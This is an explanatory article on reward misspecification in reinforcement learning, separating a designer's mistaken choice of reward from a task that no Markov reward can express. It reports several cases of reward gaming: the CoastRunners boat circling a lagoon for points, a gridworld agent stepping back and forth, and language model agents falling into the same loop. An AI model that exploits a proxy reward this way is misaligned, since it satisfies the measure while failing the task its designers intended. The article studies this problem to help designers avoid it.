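# Reward misspecification: tasks a reward cannot express versus mistakes by the designer

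## What are the two ways a reward can come out wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. The designer chooses the reward, hoping that an agent that earns a lot of it will also do the intended job. Reward misspecification occurs when the agent earns a high reward but does the job badly. This can happen because the designer chose a wrong reward when a right one was available, or because no right one was possible given the information the reward could depend on.

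*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a wrong choice of reward. Most players of the video game CoastRunners think the aim is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The team used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. A reward for crossing the finish line would have ranked finishing the race above circling in the lagoon.

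In an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), an agent on a grid can move left, right, up or down, and its task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward that depends only on the agent's position and current move can capture this task, because the position does not record which way the agent was already going. The example requires every cell to matter, as when the agent starts in a random cell or sometimes slips off course. If the agent always starts in the same cell and never slips, a designer could reward it for staying on the straight lines that lead out of that cell. DeepMind's summary of the same work (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that no reward over position can capture even from a fixed start, which is to go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise.

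### States, rewards and values

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, a starting state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a, moves to the next state s′ and receives a reward.

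The state is the description of the situation that the reward and the agent's choice may depend on. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes it as information that is enough to predict the next reward and the next state. A Markov reward is a number R(s, a, s′) that depends only on the current state, action and next state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example of a non-Markov reward, in which an agent in a simulated office earns 1, 2 and 10 for completing sub-tasks in a set order. If the state records only the agent's location, reaching the same place can earn 10 or nothing, depending on where the agent has been.

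A policy specifies which action to take in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. The return of that run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of the policy is its expected return from the starting state.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilds the boat race on a grid small enough to calculate values by hand. Eight cells form a square track around a wall, and the middle cell of each side has an arrow pointing clockwise. Every step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction adds 3. An agent that laps the track clockwise alternates between arrow tiles and corners, so its rewards run +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. An agent that moves back and forth between a corner and the next arrow tile clockwise gets the same sequence. With γ = 0.9, either policy has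 a value of (2 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), about 5.8, over an endless run, and the two tie at any other discount as well.

### The task and the reward

Abel, Dabney and their co-authors separate the task from the reward with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward, hoping that Bob will carry out the task by maximising the reward. Defining the task is separate from finding a signal that can convey it, and in this picture the reward is only the signal. Alice may also know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) similarly allows the designer's goals to concern observations that never reach the agent.

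A reward can be wrong only if it is distinct from the task. If the score were the task, the boat in the lagoon would be a success. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to the form of a sentence and a preference over behaviour to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know which behaviours it helps rank above others.

To ask whether a reward matches a task, one has to state the task without mentioning reward. Abel, Dabney and their co-authors do so in three forms:

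- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which can express preferences such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a sub-goal within twenty.

A reward realises a task over policies when the policies' values from the starting state satisfy the task's constraints. If the task is a ranking of trajectories, the trajectories' returns must satisfy the constraints.

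Much of the field assumes the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions a preference must meet for a Markov reward to capture it, and tasks like the one on the grid violate one of them.

### One counterfactual

A mismatch between the reward and the intended task is a designer error if some other Markov reward would have matched the task with the same environment, state and discount factor. If no such reward exists, the task is inexpressible over that state.

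A Markov reward can express the task in the grid boat race. Leike and colleagues scored their agents by a hidden measure, the number of clockwise moves minus the number of counterclockwise moves, which is the same as a reward of +1 for each clockwise move and −1 for each counterclockwise move. Under this reward, with γ = 0.9, endless laps are worth 10 and stepping back and forth is worth about 0.5. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained ten agents on this true score, and all ten learned to circle the track and earned the maximum. They report that an agent trained on the arrow points alone finds the exploit by itself. The agents had the same board and the same four moves, so the difference in behavior comes from the reward.

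Because the arrow points leave the two policies tied, an agent's existing tendencies can decide which one it follows. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on a text version of the grid, in 50-step episodes and without explaining the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell into the two-cell loop and averaged 12.66 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.42. Neither model had trained on this grid, so the result is weaker evidence about the reward than the work of Huang and colleagues. But it does show that a proxy reward (the reward the agent actually optimises, where it differs from the task) can be flawed even when one run under it goes well.

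Other accounts of the original game classify the failure differently. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as reward shaping, meaning extra reward given along the way to make learning easier, and notes that they changed which policy was optimal. This describes the points' effect better than their origin, since they were the game's own score and OpenAI took them for a measure of success. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, sort such failures into flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments, and they think it unlikely that the boat would have circled forever on a course without a lagoon. They may well be right, but the counterfactual keeps the lagoon and changes only the reward, because the aim is to find out what a better reward could have achieved.

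"Designer error" implies no negligence here. A matching reward may exist and still be very hard to find.

### Splitting the shortfall

A designer can also err on a task that no reward could have captured in full, so it helps to measure the two losses separately. Let d(R) measure how far a reward R falls short of matching the task, with d(R) = 0 for a match. Write R_w for the reward the designer wrote, and d* for the smallest shortfall that any Markov reward over the given state can reach. Then

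d(R_w) = d* + [d(R_w) − d*].

We call d* the expressibility gap and the term in brackets the design gap. Neither gap can be negative. This split is a new way to organize the terms, not an established result, and Abel, Dabney and their co-authors do not use it.

Suppose Alice wants the boat to go all the way round the grid track, in either direction. Clockwise laps and counterclockwise laps are then the two acceptable policies. Let d be the number of these that fail to score strictly higher than every unacceptable policy. Under the arrow points, d is 2, because clockwise laps tie with stepping back and forth and counterclockwise laps lose a point at every step. A reward of +1 for each clockwise move and −1 for each counterclockwise move lowers d to 1, because clockwise laps then score higher than every other policy. No Markov reward over position lowers d to 0. The original d of 2 is therefore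 the sum of an expressibility gap of 1 and a design gap of 1, and a more careful choice of reward could have removed only the design gap.

Statisticians use the same arithmetic for a learning method that picks a predictor from a limited family. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes approximation error as the distance between the best predictor in the family and the best predictor possible, and estimation error as the average distance between the learned predictor and the best in the family. In reward design, the family is the set of Markov rewards over the given state. A larger family commonly goes with a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error. Similarly, a richer state enlarges the set of rewards and may give the designer more ways to choose badly. Estimation error generally shrinks as data accumulate, but the design gap has no sample size, so nothing guarantees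 that it will shrink.

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) includes a further term, algorithmic error, for methods that would miss the best predictor in the family even with unlimited data. The equivalent here is an agent that fails to maximise the reward it has. For example, when Huang and colleagues discounted future reward more heavily on the boat grid, the agent failed to learn the loop at all. This kind of failure belongs to neither gap, but a designer who sees only the bad behaviour can easily mistake it for a bad reward.

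### Expressible over which state, and by what standard?

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the direction of Bob's last step as well as his position, Alice can reward him for every step that repeats that direction. This makes the straight-line task expressible on the same grid, with the same moves. A task is therefore inexpressible only relative to a particular choice of state. In many projects, one person chooses both the state and the reward, so a task may be inexpressible because of a human choice. The term "designer error" here covers only mistakes in choosing the reward.

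Both gaps also depend on what counts as a match. The least demanding standard is that the policy that maximises the reward should be one Alice accepts. By this standard, a reward can express the task in which the boat may go either way, because rewarding clockwise moves produces clockwise laps, which Alice accepts. The expressibility gap was 1 only because the count required both directions to beat everything else.

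The requirement that a reward pick out the right set of acceptable policies has a strict and a lenient version. The strict version requires all acceptable policies to be exactly optimal. The lenient one lets their values differ as long as each is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. Abel, Dabney and their co-authors show that the choice of version can determine whether a suitable Markov reward exists. Their example has two states with two actions in each, and the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both. Any Markov reward that makes the other three policies equally good makes the unacceptable one just as good, so none meets the strict version. Giving the second action a lower reward than the first in each state meets the lenient version, because all three acceptable policies then have higher values than the unacceptable one.

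Getting the full ranking right is a stricter standard, because the reward has to reproduce every comparison Alice makes. Abel, Dabney and their co-authors argue for this standard using a grid that contains a goal and a fire. A task stated only as "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the starting cell, because neither is optimal. Alice presumably cares about the difference, and an agent that is still learning will spend much of its time on suboptimal policies like these.

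## Which tasks can no Markov reward express, and what does the designer write instead?

The straight-line task on the grid is one instance of a general result. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that for acceptable sets, policy rankings and trajectory rankings, there are pairs of an environment and a task for which no Markov reward realises the task in that environment. The theorem doesn't establish how common such pairs are.

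Abel and Ho later restated the result informally in a stronger form, in which "any finite" environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. Taken literally, this is false. In an environment with a single state, a deterministic policy is a choice of one action to repeat forever. A reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for every other action then expresses any acceptable set. The original wording is more reliable because it covers only "some" environments.

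### Using each of two actions once

Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove the theorem for all three kinds of task with one small example. In a two-step version, an agent chooses between action 1 and action 2 twice in a row. The task is to use each action exactly once. The state records whether the agent is making its first or second choice, but not what it did before.

Write 12 for the policy that takes action 1 first and action 2 second, and name the others in the same way. Policies 12 and 21 are acceptable, while 11 and 22 are not. Let x_i be the reward for taking action i at the first choice, and y_j the reward for taking action j at the second, with any discount already included in y_j. The value of policy ij is then

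V(ij) = x_i + y_j.

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives x₁ + y₂ + x₂ + y₁. Adding the values of the two unacceptable ones gives the same four numbers, so

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22).

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward expresses the task. This holds under the lenient standard as well as the strict one, because the proof does not require the acceptable policies to tie. It also holds for the other two kinds of task. A ranking of policies that puts 12 and 21 above 11 and 22 requires the same inequality, and so does the matching ranking of trajectories, since each policy here produces exactly one trajectory. Abel, Dabney and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities would not help.

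Alice still has to write some reward. Suppose she gives 1 point for taking action 1 first and 1 point for taking action 2 second. Policy 12 then has a value of 2, and the two unacceptable policies, 11 and 22, have a value of 1 each. Policy 21 is also acceptable, but it has a value of 0 and so ranks below both unacceptable policies.

She could not have avoided this by choosing different numbers. For 12 to be the single best policy, action 1 must have a higher reward than action 2 at the first choice and a lower reward at the second. Policy 21 then takes the lower-reward action both times, so it always scores lowest. If Alice instead requires 12 and 21 to score the same, either all four policies tie or one of the unacceptable ones scores highest. She had to use a proxy, since no reward over this state matches the task.

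An agent that maximises Alice's reward performs the task, because 12 is acceptable. In this version of the task, the forced proxy does no harm as long as the agent finds the optimum.

### When the first action can slip

A little randomness makes the forced proxy costly even at the optimum. The following numbers are an original calculation and not a published result.

Suppose the first action slips 20 percent of the time, so that the agent chooses one action and the other happens. The second action never slips, and the task is still for each action to happen exactly once. The state at the second choice does not show which action happened first, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot react to a slip. Policies 12 and 21 succeed 80 percent of the time, when there is no slip. Policies 11 and 22 succeed only when there is a slip, so their success rate is 20 percent. Choosing at random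 gives a success rate in between. An agent that remembers which action happened first can take the other one next and succeed every time.

Let the shortfall d(R) be the failure rate of the policy that maximises R. Alice's reward for "action 1 first, action 2 second" leads to policy 12 and a shortfall of 0.2. No Markov reward over this state does better, so the expressibility gap d* is 0.2. Now suppose that she makes a mistake and gives a point for action 1 at both choices. The agent learns policy 11 and fails 80 percent of the time. The shortfall splits as

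0.8 = 0.2 + 0.6,

where 0.2 is forced and 0.6 is Alice's error.

Both the agent and the reward need memory to recover the forced 0.2. Under a Markov reward, the action with the higher reward at the second choice is the same whatever happened at the first, so even an agent with perfect memory would have no incentive to use it. If the state recorded the first action, both the agent and the reward could respond to a slip.

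### How far apart the acceptable policies lie

No Markov reward can express the two-choice task or the straight-line task, because in each the acceptable policies are too far apart. Call two policies neighbours if they differ in exactly one state. While proving that an algorithm can decide whether a task is expressible, Abel, Dabney and colleagues show that every expressible set of acceptable policies is connected, meaning that one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by moving between neighbours that are all acceptable.

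The proof starts from an acceptable policy that is not yet optimal. By a standard policy improvement theorem, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good, and therefore also acceptable. Repeating this step leads to an optimal policy through acceptable policies only. Any two optimal policies are also connected, because changing one's actions to the other's, one state at a time, yields only optimal policies.

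Policies 12 and 21 differ in both states, and the only policies between them are 11 and 22. On the grid, "always left" and "always up" differ in every cell. Any policy between them goes left in some cells and up in others, so it does not keep to one direction.

To find out how often this failure occurs, Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and checked whether any Markov reward expressed each set, under both the strict and the lenient standard. The defaults, listed in their appendix, were four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95, randomly drawn transition probabilities and two acceptable policies per set. They then varied one feature at a time, including the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor and the randomness of the transitions.

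In nearly every setting, some of the sets of policies were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the lenient standard than under the strict one. The expressible share fell as the sets grew, and fell most strikingly as the policies within a set became more different from each other. The researchers caution that these trends may depend on the environments they used.

The connectedness argument explains the effect of spreading the policies out. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, and each policy has only 8 neighbours among the other 80. A Markov reward can express an acceptable set of two policies only if they are neighbours, so at most one in ten pairs drawn uniformly at random is expressible.

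Real designers do not pick acceptable policies at random, though. Someone who wants a robot to reach a door will accept many policies that differ only in small details, and such a set is more likely to be connected than a random one. So while the experiment is good evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived cases, it is weak evidence of how often a designer will meet one.

### Several goals, aversion to risk, and keeping options open

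Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study families of tasks that people want done. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies, including stochastic ones, and work out when a Markov reward can reproduce that ranking.

Their first family combines several rewards by a rule. The rule might maximise whichever reward is doing worst, maximise one reward as long as another stays above a threshold, give one reward strict priority over the next, or count how many rewards reach their thresholds. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the resulting ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. This is because a policy's value is a sum, over states and actions, of each reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to earn it. Value is therefore linear in these visit counts, just as V(ij) was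 a plain sum in the two-choice task. A combining rule that is not linear cannot be turned into a single reward.

All four rules above fail this test except in degenerate cases. The worst-off rule, for example, reduces to a single reward if one reward is never higher than any of the others, because the rest never matter. The threshold rule reduces to a single reward if every policy meets the threshold, if no policy exceeds it, or if both rewards rank the policies identically.

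A small example shows what happens when a designer uses a weighted sum anyway. An agent has one state and two actions, A and B. Action A gives 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and B gives the reverse. With γ = 0.9, always taking A gives a discounted return of 10 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and always taking B gives 0 and 10. Flipping a fair coin at every step gives an expected return of 5 on each. If the designer wants to maximize the lower of the two expected returns, the coin flip is the best policy over this state, and always taking A and always taking B are the two worst.

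Suppose the designer adds the two rewards together with weights. If the first weighs more, the agent always takes A, and if the second weighs more, it always takes B. These are the behaviours the designer likes least, so any unequal weighting does worse than the forced proxy for "use each action once", which had an acceptable optimum. If the weights are equal, all policies tie, and the agent has no reason to prefer the best policy to the worst.

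The second family of tasks involves risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble's expected reward is 5.5. Economists model this preference by passing the payoff through a function that rises more and more slowly, so that the second million is worth less than the first. In reinforcement learning, the designer would need a new Markov reward whose return is that function of the old return.

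Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can express a curved function of another Markov reward's return. If two Markov rewards rank every possible infinite trajectory in the same order, the return under one must be a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. This rules out the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists commonly use. Practitioners usually set the discount factor at 0.9 or above, so the condition is mild, and the condition may not be necessary.

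Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives either 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. If the two random outcomes are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what came first gives a total of 1 every time, so this second policy is better once the designer multiplies the variance by more than 2. The same policy succeeds every time in the slipping version of the two-action task, and it needs memory here for the same reason. A designer restricted to a Markov reward has to use the expected total without the variance penalty, and an agent that maximises it always chooses 1.

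The result concerns "every conceivable trajectory", but real environments allow only some. In an environment shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached along only one path, the final state identifies the whole trajectory. A designer can therefore assign any function of the return as a reward at the end of each path. Skalse and Abate reply that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

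The same issue determines whether an ordinary reward can express their third family, modal tasks. These tasks concern what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent to go back. Skalse and Abate model such a task with a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition probabilities makes no real difference.

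In a known building, a designer could list every room with no way back and penalise the agent for entering one, but the list would be wrong in a different building. Skalse and Abate conclude that rewards are largely unable to capture modal tasks, since the point of reinforcement learning is to act in environments that nobody has mapped. That is a fair criticism of the usefulness of such rewards. But once the environment is fixed, a Markov reward can express a modal task, and a designer who omits a room from the list has made a mistake that a better reward would have avoided. The practical case for modal tasks is strongest when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate suggest that a robot trained in simulation should avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger, because the simulation may understate the risk.

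Abel, Dabney and colleagues have a related result about two environments, A and B, which have the same two states. In A, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In B, the effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. This means going to the first state and staying there in A, and going to the second state and staying there in B. A reward that depends only on the state can express the task in either environment, but no single reward of this kind expresses it in both. A reward that also depended on the action could favor the two required actions, so this example is weaker than the result on modal tasks. It shows that a reward that is right in one environment can be wrong in another, even when the agent's instructions are the same.

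### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction and ask which preferences a Markov reward can capture. They consider preferences between histories, which are finite records of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if five axioms hold, and they have also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The axioms are:

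- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Being indifferent is allowed, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A and otherwise C is at least as good as the same chance of B and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
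- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories changes the gap between them only by a discount.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each history has a numerical utility and that the better lottery is the one with the higher expected utility. A designer can then set the reward at each step to the resulting change in utility, but this reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom makes it possible to base the reward on the latest step alone.

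To see how it works, let t be a single step and let A and B be two possible continuations. Write u for utility and γ(t) for the discount attached to the step. The axiom amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, the step earns a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.9. Then the step followed by A is worth 1 + 9 = 10, and the step followed by B is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. The gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4, or 0.9 times its original size. The step adds the same reward to both continuations and discounts their values, but it cannot change how they compare in any other way.

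Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without numerical utilities, and their version is simplest when there is no discounting. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two histories the agent gets, and one of them must begin with the extra step t. The agent should not care which history has the extra step, even if it much prefers one history to the other.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier proposed a condition that is easier to grasp, called memorylessness. In their example, an agent can reach a state by two routes and leave it in two ways. If it prefers one way of leaving after arriving by one route, it must also prefer that way after arriving by the other. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal indifference without the requirement that the discount be at most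 1.

The two-action task violates this condition. Alice prefers action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2. The sign of the gap between the two continuations therefore depends on the step before them, and no discount can produce that dependence. The straight-line task violates the condition in the same way.

The variance-penalty example also breaks temporal indifference, and Bowling and colleagues note that a richer state fixes this. Other tasks in Skalse and Abate's families break one of the first four axioms, so even a reward based on the full history may not be enough to express them. Thresholds can break both independence and continuity. Strict priorities break continuity, and in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) show that dropping continuity leads to rewards that are ordered lists of numbers. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out that anyone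 who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on one scale. Modal tasks fall outside this classification because two identical histories can differ in what else the agent could have done.

Unlike the earlier results, the theorem lets the discount vary from step to step, so a designer who has to use one fixed discount can express somewhat less than the five axioms allow. The theorem also differs in covering preferences over all histories, including those a given environment cannot produce. A task may therefore break an axiom and still be expressible in a particular environment, as the straight-line task is when the agent has a fixed start and never slips.

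### Why not reward a single acceptable policy?

One objection to all of this is that a designer can make any deterministic policy over the state optimal by giving 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for every other action. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and say that if a task is just one such policy, expressibility becomes "rather trivial". So Alice could choose any acceptable policy, reward it and disregard the others, as she did with policy 12.

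Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe a small exception. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they always have the same value, so no reward can make one strictly better. This hardly matters in practice, because the two policies behave identically. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by treating policies that produce the same histories as equally good.

Skalse and Abate also show that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward exactly when the designer can list permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists. In the two-choice task, lists that allow both 12 and 21 must permit both actions at both choices, so they also allow 11 and 22. The result also implies that no Markov reward can make a randomised policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one.

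The objection is correct when some acceptable policy is deterministic and needs no memory, and the agent is certain to find the optimum. Several of the tasks above have no such policy. When the first action can slip, no policy that depends only on the current state succeeds more than 80 percent of the time, so there is no fully successful policy to reward. When the designer cares about the worse of two rewards, the best policy that depends only on the current state chooses by coin flip, so it isn't deterministic.

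The method also requires Alice to know in advance what an acceptable policy does in every state. She could then program the policy directly and would hardly need a learning agent. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals in terms of behaviour reduces the agent's work to carrying out a policy that somebody else has already found.

The most common difficulty is that agents often fail to find the optimal policy, as Skalse and Abate note about robotics. The reward then has to be a good guide to choosing among imperfect policies.

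Alice's reward can increase while the agent gets worse at the task. Suppose an agent starts with policy 21, which does the job perfectly and has a value of 0. Changing either of its choices raises the value to 1 but makes it fail. It succeeds again only when both have changed, with a value of 2. If training stops after one change, the agent has more reward but is unable to do the task. Likewise, if Alice trained two agents and kept the one with the higher reward, she would discard an agent that follows 21 in favour of one that follows 11.

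Skalse and Abate conclude that the only robust solution is for the reward to rank all policies correctly. Most designers need only the right order among the policies that training is likely to produce. But a Markov reward may be unable to express even a small partial ranking. In the two-choice task, Alice only needs 12 and 21 to each beat 11 and 22, which makes four comparisons. For 12 to beat 22, action 1 must earn more than action 2 at the first choice, and for 21 to beat 11, it must earn less. The other two comparisons conflict in the same way at the second choice, so no Markov reward can satisfy more than two of the four.

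## What mistakes do designers make, and how far does more care correct them?

Designers also write bad rewards for tasks that a Markov reward can fully express. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied one such task in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The task's true measure of success is a Markov reward over the agent's state, so any mismatch between a designer's reward and that measure is the designer's error.

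The task takes place in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between cells. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat, or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent is not thirsty. On each step the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

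The state records the agent's position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Each reward in the study is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] gives a point for every step without hunger, which is exactly the measure of success.

Booth and colleagues first surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and train the best agent they could. All 30 had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course. Most were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" here means trained but not necessarily experienced.

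Every algorithm available to the participants could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97 percent of them added rewards or penalties for something other than the measure of success, and 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. A reward failed if its optimal policy did worse than the best possible policy in at least one placement of the food and water. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the submitted rewards were valid, but only 47 percent were valid when they were as far apart as possible. A designer who tested only the easy layouts would have missed many of the errors.

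### Scoring situations when the agent adds up rewards

Most participants (83 percent) chose their reward values by judging how good each situation was. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they thought best, and −1 to being both, which they thought worst. They thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so they gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. These are reasonable ratings of single moments, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. Booth and colleagues found that the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

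The following numbers are an original calculation that shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid, and ignore discounting. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. An agent that goes to eat and comes back earns, on average:

- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food, if it is lucky enough not to become thirsty;
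- 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 at the food, because it eats for ten steps on average and is thirsty after the tenth;
- 9 × (−1) = −9 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty;
- 0.3 for the drink at the end.

The agent earns 2.65 from the trip, which takes 29 steps, and 8.7 from staying at the water for the same time. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], it earns 10 from the trip and nothing from staying at the water.

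Lowering the 0.3 to 0 would not fix the reward, because the trip would then earn −0.35 and staying at the water would earn 0. The penalty of −1 also has to shrink, because the agent incurs it at every step of the walk back. One participant noticed this problem, but only about 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

Noticing the problem did not always prevent it. Another participant warned that the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives 0.5 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. This reward is valid when the food and water are in adjacent corners and fails when they are in opposite ones.

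### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 percent) overfit their reward, meaning that it suited a particular algorithm or its settings and worked less well with others. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which a standard algorithm called DDQN spent about 138,000 training steps without hunger, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which DDQN managed about 1,000.

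The test for overfitting was strict. The researchers retrained agents with three standard algorithms instead of each participant's own, and counted a reward as overfit if an earlier attempt by the same person did much better with any of the three. The participants' task was to find one good combination of reward and algorithm, so a reward that suited only their own algorithm was not necessarily a mistake.

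The researchers' computer experiments are better evidence that the problem is general. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the true task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1).

An overfit reward may still encode the task correctly, and trial and error does not distinguish overfitting from encoding the wrong task. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one as a setting to help the algorithm learn.

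### Eight checks and nineteen driving papers

A designer can find some errors without training an agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks. Failing any of checks 1 to 4 means the reward has a fault, while failing any of checks 5 to 8 is a warning.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for how the agent behaves instead of what it achieves, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
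| 2. Order of preference | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | A gamble that the reward makes worthwhile and people would refuse |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A pattern of bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward leaves out |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
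| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that serve only to improve a particular agent's performance |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper that omits the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions for ending a run |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 clearly used reward shaping and that another two arguably did. Some of the rewards favoured staying near the centre of the lane, and others penalised changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a car should sometimes change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian. One of the teams noted that their car took poor lines through bends because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

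For the check on preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine papers for which they could calculate both returns, the drive that crashed had the higher return.

The other two rewards ranked parking above a certain crash, so the next step was to find how likely a crash had to be before parking became the better choice. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds on 90 percent of trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats staying parked. Driving and parking are equally good when one trip in six ends in a crash. If the designer wants to allow no more than one crash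 in 100,000 trips, the penalty for a crash has to be about 1,000,000, so 50 is far too small even though it is five times the reward for a successful trip.

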